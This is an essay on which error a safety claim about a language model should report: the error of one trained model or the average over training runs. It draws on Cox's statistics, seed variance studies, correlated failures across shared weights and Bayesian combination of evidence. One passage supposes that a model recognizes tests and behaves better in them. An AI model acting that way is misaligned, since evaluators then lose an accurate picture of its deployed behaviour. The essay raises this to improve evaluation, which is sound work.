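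## Which error a safety claim should report

A hospital that plans to use a released model and a laboratory that plans to copy its training method may both ask whether the safety training generalizes. The hospital needs to know the conditional error of the model it will use. The laboratory will train its own models, so it needs to know the marginal error, which is the average error across the models the method could produce.

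### The argument for the conditional error

The argument for reporting the conditional error starts from the premise that only a model people use can harm anyone. The developer deploys one model, and the run that produced it is over, so its weights no longer depend on chance. The models that other runs would have produced don't exist or aren't used. The harm from this deployment therefore depends only on Err_T(Q) for the run that took place, even if 99 other runs would have produced worse models.

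A well-known statistical example from Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958) supports this reasoning. An experimenter wants to learn about an unknown mean and takes a single reading from one of two normal distributions with that mean. A random device picks the distribution with equal probability. The first has a much larger standard deviation, σ1, than the second, σ2, and the experimenter knows which one the reading came from. Later writers replaced the distributions with an imprecise and a precise measuring instrument, and the random device with a coin toss.

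Suppose the experimenter wants to test whether the mean is zero or positive, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. She could set each instrument's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate. But Cox shows that a different rule detects a positive mean more often, on average over the coin toss, if that mean is about as large as σ1.

| Rule | Threshold and false alarms, imprecise instrument | Threshold and false alarms, precise instrument | Average false alarm rate |
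|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk with each instrument | 1.64 σ1, 5% | 1.64 σ2, 5% | 5% |
| Best on average | 1.28 σ1, 10% | 5 σ2, almost none | 5% |

Both rules have an average false alarm rate of 5%. But an experimenter who follows the second rule and knows she used the imprecise instrument has a 10% risk of a false alarm. Cox accepts the second rule for someone who only wants certain long-run properties, although he doubts that this is a sensible aim here. He calls the rule "surely no good" for someone who wants to learn from the data she has.

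*Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) makes the same point about confidence intervals, which can be shorter on average if they only have to be right 95% of the time across both instruments. Mayo (2017), in *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example*, describes two scales, one that is always right and one that is right half the time. If a coin toss decides which scale to use, a reading is right three quarters of the time on average. But someone who knows she used the unreliable scale should give her reading only a 50% chance of being right.

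Under the *conditionality principle*, which generalizes from such cases, conclusions should depend only on the experiment that actually took place. *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (2026) separates a weak version of the principle from a strong one. The weak version covers cases like Cox's, in which chance selects one of several experiments. The strong version also applies within a single experiment, to any *ancillary statistic*, which is a quantity whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown value. The strong version is harder to defend because an ancillary statistic can become informative when the distribution of another one changes, as *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence* (2022) shows. The argument for the conditional error needs only the weak version, because chance in training selects one model much as the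 coin selects one instrument.

### What the developer does not know

Cox's experimenter knows how precise her instrument is, but a developer who knows which model she has still doesn't know its error on deployment inputs that nobody has sampled yet. She is more like someone who has picked one of Mayo's two scales at random and finds no label on it.

She can check the scale five times with an object of known weight. The good scale will always pass all five checks, and the bad one will pass all five with a probability of 1/32. If the scale passes, the probability that it is the good one rises from 50% to 97%. If it had instead come from a crate with nine bad scales for every good one, the same five correct readings would raise the probability from 10% to 78%. How confident she should be in her scale therefore depends partly on the other scales in the crate, even though she will never use them.

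The models from other runs are like those other scales. They harm nobody, so they don't belong in the estimand, but they can still be evidence about the model in use. Cox's paper allows for this, noting general agreement that if a random procedure with known probabilities selected the population under study, the analysis should use Bayes's theorem to combine those probabilities with the data. Training is such a procedure, although we usually know its probabilities only roughly.

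The idea that only the actual case matters can be taken too far. A user who cares only about his own next prompt might object that even the conditional error is an average over other people's inputs. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (Vovk, 2024) illustrates the problem with a sequence of number pairs. In every pair so far, the second number has equalled the first, and no first number has occurred twice. If the pairs are independent draws from one distribution, we can confidently predict that the next pair will match too. But if we treat the first numbers as fixed, each could have its own rule for the second, and the earlier pairs give us no information about the next.

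Vovk finds Cox's example very compelling but points out that it doesn't require this stricter kind of conditioning. Similarly, a safety claim can hold the training run fixed, because the developer has the weights, and still average over inputs. A test can inform us about deployment only if we treat the test prompts and the deployment inputs as draws from the same or similar distributions.

### The argument for the marginal error

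Many people have to choose a procedure before the model exists. Researchers recommend methods to readers who will train their own models, other laboratories decide whether to adopt those methods, and rule-makers decide whether to accept or require them. None of these people can measure a future model's conditional error, so they have to rely on its expected value, the marginal error. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the procedure with the lowest marginal error also has the lowest expected harm.

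In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make this distinction for BERT, an early language model, contrasting the trained model, which they call an artifact, with the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had studied the original BERT, a single artifact, so they pretrained 25 new ones from different seeds. On most tasks, the original scored within the range of the new models. But it did better than all 25 on one standard task and worse than all 25 on another, perhaps partly because of small differences in the training set-up. A researcher who took the original's scores as typical of the procedure could have overestimated the procedure's performance on the first task and underestimated it on the second.

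For claims about a procedure, Sellam and colleagues recommend averaging over seeds and calculating an interval that accounts for variation in both the seeds and the test examples. To evaluate a change that can be applied to any pretrained model, a researcher can apply it to each of the 25 pretrained models and compare each one with its modified version, which cancels out much of the random variation from pretraining.

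Published comparisons of methods often use less evidence than this. One example is research on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a finished model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) finds that researchers commonly train one model and repeat only the unlearning, with three to ten seeds. The average over those seeds is a marginal error for that one starting model, but most readers who adopt the method will apply it to a different model.

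A developer needs the marginal error when choosing a training procedure and the conditional error when deciding whether to release the trained model. A reader's comment on Mayo's post quotes the statistician Erich Lehmann, who wrote in 1993 that statistics lacked clear principles for choosing between such frames of reference and that the choice must depend partly on context. For safety claims, the context usually determines which error to report, because it is clear whether the reader is choosing a model or a procedure.

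### What an average can hide

The main objection to the marginal error is that an average can hide large differences between runs. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) describes three runs, each with a different seed, that continued training an agent to defend a simulated computer network. Against one type of attacker, the agent's score changed by −66, +93 and −119 points. The average of −31 suggests that more training does slight harm, but one run clearly improved the agent and another clearly made it worse. Against a second type of attacker, all three runs improved the agent on average.

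*ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish language model, gives a similar example. Three models trained with the same recipe but different seeds had 46, 30 and 59 failures on the same identity test, compared with 38 for the model that the developers had already released. The new recipe looks worse on average, with 45 failures, although one of its three models did better than the released one.

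A defender of claims about procedures can reply that a paper can report more than the average. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines methods that train a model on its own answers. In each of three runs of one method, the model learned to solve 18 to 20 new problems, but it lost the ability to solve 11 others in one run, 24 in another and 29 in the third. The paper reports this spread and does not pool the runs into a single significance test, because three seeds are too few.

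A rule-maker enforcing a limit can instead ask for the probability that a run's error will exceed it, P(Err_T(Q) > limit). Suppose the limit is 3%. One procedure has a marginal error of 1.5% and a between-run standard deviation of 0.75 points, and another has a marginal error of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, about one run in 44 of the first procedure will exceed the limit, and almost none of the second will. The rule-maker may reasonably prefer the second, even though its average error is higher.

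This reply answers the objection, but it requires more evidence, since five clean runs are compatible with a 45% chance that any given run is bad. The reply also changes what the argument supports. People who choose procedures need to know the whole distribution of conditional errors, and the marginal error is only its mean.

### Many copies of one model

If every user had a separately trained model, the overall failure rate would be close to the marginal error, because good and bad runs would largely balance out. But users of a commercial model usually share one set of weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, for example, said that all the servers for a Claude model load the same unchanging file (quoted in Willison, 2024). The failure rate across users is therefore averaged over many inputs but not over training runs.

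Suppose a procedure has a marginal error of 2% and a between-run standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and users send N = 1,000,000 requests. The expected number of failures is 20,000, whether one model answers them all or a million separately trained models answer one each. But the variance of the number of failures, F, is very different:

One model: Var(F) = N × σ_W² + N² × σ_B²

N models: Var(F) = N × σ_W² + N × σ_B²

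As before, σ_W² is the average variance of a response within a run, and σ_B² is the between-run variance. With a million models, the standard deviation of F, the total number of failures, is 140, so the total will almost certainly be between 19,500 and 20,500. With one model, the standard deviation is about 10,000, so a total of 10,000 or 30,000 failures would not be surprising.

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the expected harm is the same in both cases. But harm can grow faster than that, for example when a hospital could correct a few mistakes a day but not thousands at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) studies farms that follow the same recommendation system and may therefore all use too much fertilizer, or too little, at the same time. Its economic model makes the cost proportional to the square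 of the combined error. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, procedure B from the first section would have a much higher expected harm than procedure A, although both have a marginal error of 1%. For a million requests to one model, the expected squared number of failures is about 10,000² = 100 million under A and 0.01 × 1,000,000² = 10 billion under B, or 100 times as much.

Several organizations have raised this concern. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) takes the perspective of insurers, who may face many claims at once if different customers' models fail together. It found substantial correlations, particularly between models with similar algorithms, training data or underlying foundation models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built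 on it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be cautious about acting on its own judgement partly because its errors may be "duplicated across conversations".

Extra copies of a model are also poor checks on each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected from independent answers with no shared bias. The copies tended to make the same mistake on the same question, even though they did not influence each other.

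Using a different model helps, but answers from different models still had a correlation of 0.591 in the same experiment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often. These studies measured factual errors, so the correlations for safety failures may differ.

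Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared algorithms are less dangerous than comparisons with crop failure suggest. In their main example, three candidates compete for two jobs, so one goes without whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. If the rankings are random, each candidate's chance of being left out is one third in both cases. This part of the argument doesn't apply to language models, because their total number of harmful responses isn't fixed. But Hedden and Raghavan also note that problems may be easier to detect and correct when everyone uses the same algorithm. That does apply to language models, since a failure that affects every copy is likely to be noticed sooner, and a single update can fix them all. Shared failures are therefore most worrying when serious harm could occur before the developer notices.

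### Combining the two kinds of evidence

A developer often has a test of her finished model and also some knowledge of how models from the same procedure usually perform. Cai and colleagues describe one model's error as approximately the procedure's average error plus random noise, which suggests a way to combine the two. Before the test, the marginal error m is the best estimate of the model's conditional error, with an uncertainty equal to the between-run standard deviation σ_B. The test gives a second estimate, p, with a standard error s. If all the uncertainties are roughly normal, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

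estimate = ( m/σ_B² + p/s² ) / ( 1/σ_B² + 1/s² )

Suppose the procedure averages 2% with a between-run standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and this model tests at 0.5% with a standard error of 0.5 points. The weights are 1/1² = 1 for the procedure and 1/0.5² = 4 for the test, so the estimate is (1 × 2 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.8%. Its standard error is √(1/5), or 0.45 points. The model is probably better than average for its procedure, but by less than its test result suggests, because good results are partly luck.

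The combined estimate depends heavily on how much the runs differ. If the between-run standard deviation were only 0.1 points, the estimate would be 1.9%, because a model so far below the average would be very unlikely and the good test result would almost certainly be luck. If it were 5 points, the estimate would be 0.5%, the same as the test result. A larger test also reduces the procedure's influence on the estimate. With 50 failures in 10,000 prompts, the test's standard error would be 0.07 points, and the combined estimate would be 0.51% even if the between-run standard deviation were still 1 point.

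The usual standard error can be too low when a small test finds few failures. One failure in 200 prompts gives a rate of 0.5% and a standard error of 0.5 points. But the formula uses the observed rate, and if the true rate were 2%, the standard error would be 1 point. The developer can avoid this problem by using a beta distribution to describe how the error varies between runs. Knowledge of the procedure then counts as much as 195 additional prompts with 3.9 failures. Adding the real test gives 4.9 failures in 395 prompts, or 1.2%. The simpler calculation, which relies on the 0.5-point standard error, gives this small test too much weight.

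A developer who reports a combined estimate should also report the test result by itself. Readers who disagree with her about the procedure can then do their own calculation.

### When the test prompts differ from deployment

The formula treats the test as an unbiased measurement of the model's error in deployment. If the test prompts come from a different distribution, the model's failure rate on them may differ from Err_T(Q) by an unknown amount. If the developer expects this difference to average zero, with a standard deviation of d, the variance of the test as a measure of deployment error is s² + d² instead of s². The table shows how this affects the example with a procedure average of 2% and a test result of 0.5%.

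| Uncertainty from the difference in prompts, d | Weight of the test | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | 0.8% |
| 1 point | 44% | 1.3% |
| 2 points | 19% | 1.7% |

More test prompts reduce s but not d. If d is 1 point, even unlimited prompts would bring the estimate down only to 1.25%. The developer would learn more from a smaller test with prompts that better represent deployment.

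This calculation assumes that the procedure's average error in deployment is 2%. The developer might know this from monitoring earlier models in use, if they count as runs of the same procedure. If she instead measured the 2% on the same test prompts, both figures may differ from the error in deployment, and shifting weight from one to the other won't correct that. She should then combine them as before, which gives 0.8% for the test distribution, and add the uncertainty d when she applies this estimate to deployment.

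If she also has reason to think the difference makes the error higher in deployment, for example because the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, she should raise the estimate as well as widen its interval. If she has no idea how large the difference could be, neither error estimate gives much assurance about deployment, and she needs other evidence, such as limited capabilities, which METR mainly relied on in its October 2026 review.

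### How to word the claims

A precise claim must specify which inputs and which parts of the training it covers. For inputs, NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and asks evaluators to state which they mean. Estimates of the second have wider uncertainty intervals because they also account for the selection of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger population. Both measures apply to one finished model, so a claim about a training procedure must also specify what changed between training runs.

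In the model wordings below, the numbers are invented. The first is for a claim about a finished model:

> The 3 June checkpoint of Model X, with its default settings, failed on 0.5% of 10,000 prompts (95% interval: 0.4% to 0.7%). We drew the prompts at random from the requests that users sent to our coding assistant in May, and scored one response to each. The interval covers the choice of prompts and the randomness in the responses. We did not repeat any part of the training, so the result applies only to this checkpoint.

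If the developer's staff wrote the prompts, she should say so and describe 0.5% as the failure rate on prompts of that kind, not in deployment.

A claim about the procedure needs the spread as well as the average:

> Models trained with Procedure P failed on an average of 2.0% of requests to our coding assistant in May (95% interval: 0.8% to 3.2%). We trained five models, and their failure rates had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. Each run used a new order of safety examples, newly sampled responses in reinforcement learning and 10,000 new test prompts. All five runs used the same base model and safety data, so the average applies only to training with them.

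A claim about a future model needs a prediction interval:

> We expect the next model from Procedure P to fail on between 0% and 5.0% of requests like those our coding assistant received in May (95% prediction interval). We based this prediction on five runs that differed in the order of safety examples, the responses sampled in reinforcement learning and the test prompts. We assume that we will reuse the same base model and safety data, and that failure rates are roughly normally distributed across runs. Five runs are too few to rule out an occasional model that is much worse.
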